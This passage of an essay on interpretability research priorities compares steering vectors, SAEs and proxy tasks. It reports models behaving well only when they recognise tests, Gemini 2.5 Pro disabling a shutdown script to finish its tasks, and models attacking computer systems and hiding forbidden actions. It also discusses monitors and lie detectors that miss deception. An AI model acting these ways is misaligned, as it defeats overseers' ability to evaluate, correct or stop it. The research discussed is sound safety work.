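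In their leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour during testing because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them partly meant to find cleaner directions for concepts.

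In another case the DeepMind team needed no white-box method. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which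 makes black-box monitoring less reliable. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

SAEs' poor results influenced DeepMind's change of course, but neither team changed course because one approach lost to another in a general contest. The teams disagree about when to test findings on proxy tasks. DeepMind's team advises researchers who follow their curiosity to set a time limit, then show that what they found helps with some proxy task. It looks for signs of success within two weeks. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. They consider his team unusually successful at open-ended exploration, so good work evidently doesn't require early testing.

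A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had tried. The team replied that research without a predictable use may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but that too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

### What a practical goal leaves out

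Researchers who share a goal, such as stopping a model from recognising tests, can compare a steering vector, an SAE feature and a rewritten prompt on a single measure. But a higher rate of misbehaviour is an improvement only if the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and did not cause the misbehaviour itself. Honesty steering misled the agent in AuditBench in a similar way. Researchers therefore still have to find out what the vector changed inside the model.

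Proxy tasks can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly tells itself to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They advise researchers to look for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, objects that they do not say who should do this, when or how.

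Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to explain how a network computes its answers, but researchers with a practical goal need to explain only as much as their task requires. A monitor may only need to recognise deception, whereas people investigating why a model attacked a computer system need to find the cause. The DeepMind team accepts this and says that its programme is not really mechanistic interpretability but something broader. Judging methods by usefulness therefore settles which one to use, but not whether the more ambitious project of explaining how networks compute their answers could succeed.

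### Which claims can be tested now

The case for waiting is weak when the task is detecting named concepts or steering towards them. Probes and SAEs have both had years of development, and a detection score measures almost exactly what a detector is meant to do. It is reasonable to allow more time for newer methods, such as Sharkey's parameter decomposition. But their supporters should say what they expect the method to achieve and by when, since otherwise they could attribute any loss to the method being new.

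Audits can also be used already to compare rival approaches, but their results are more provisional. Nanda and colleagues regard the search for a planted goal as a good proxy task because it tests whether researchers understand a model. They also warn that models built for such tests may have quirks that ordinary models lack, and the experiments in *The Model Organism Lottery* support this warning.

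The worry about scores is strongest for claims about mechanisms, where ranking circuits by faithfulness could put the wrong one first. Researchers can instead run a narrower test, using each of two explanations of the same behaviour to predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried. Nanda and colleagues accept this kind of prediction as a proxy task in its own right.

Predictions could also help decide between neurons and SAE features as units of explanation. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions of neurons partly by using them to predict when the neurons will fire, and researchers could test SAE features the same way on the same text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that mechanistic researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Descriptions that work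 on familiar text may not achieve that, so the test should include unfamiliar situations.

In all these cases, researchers could still abandon a good method because it lost a test, but this risk matters more for how they use the result than for whether they should run the test. A loss applies only to the models, tools and tasks tested. Researchers can repeat the test when these change, as they are now doing with neurons, if somebody has maintained the losing method.
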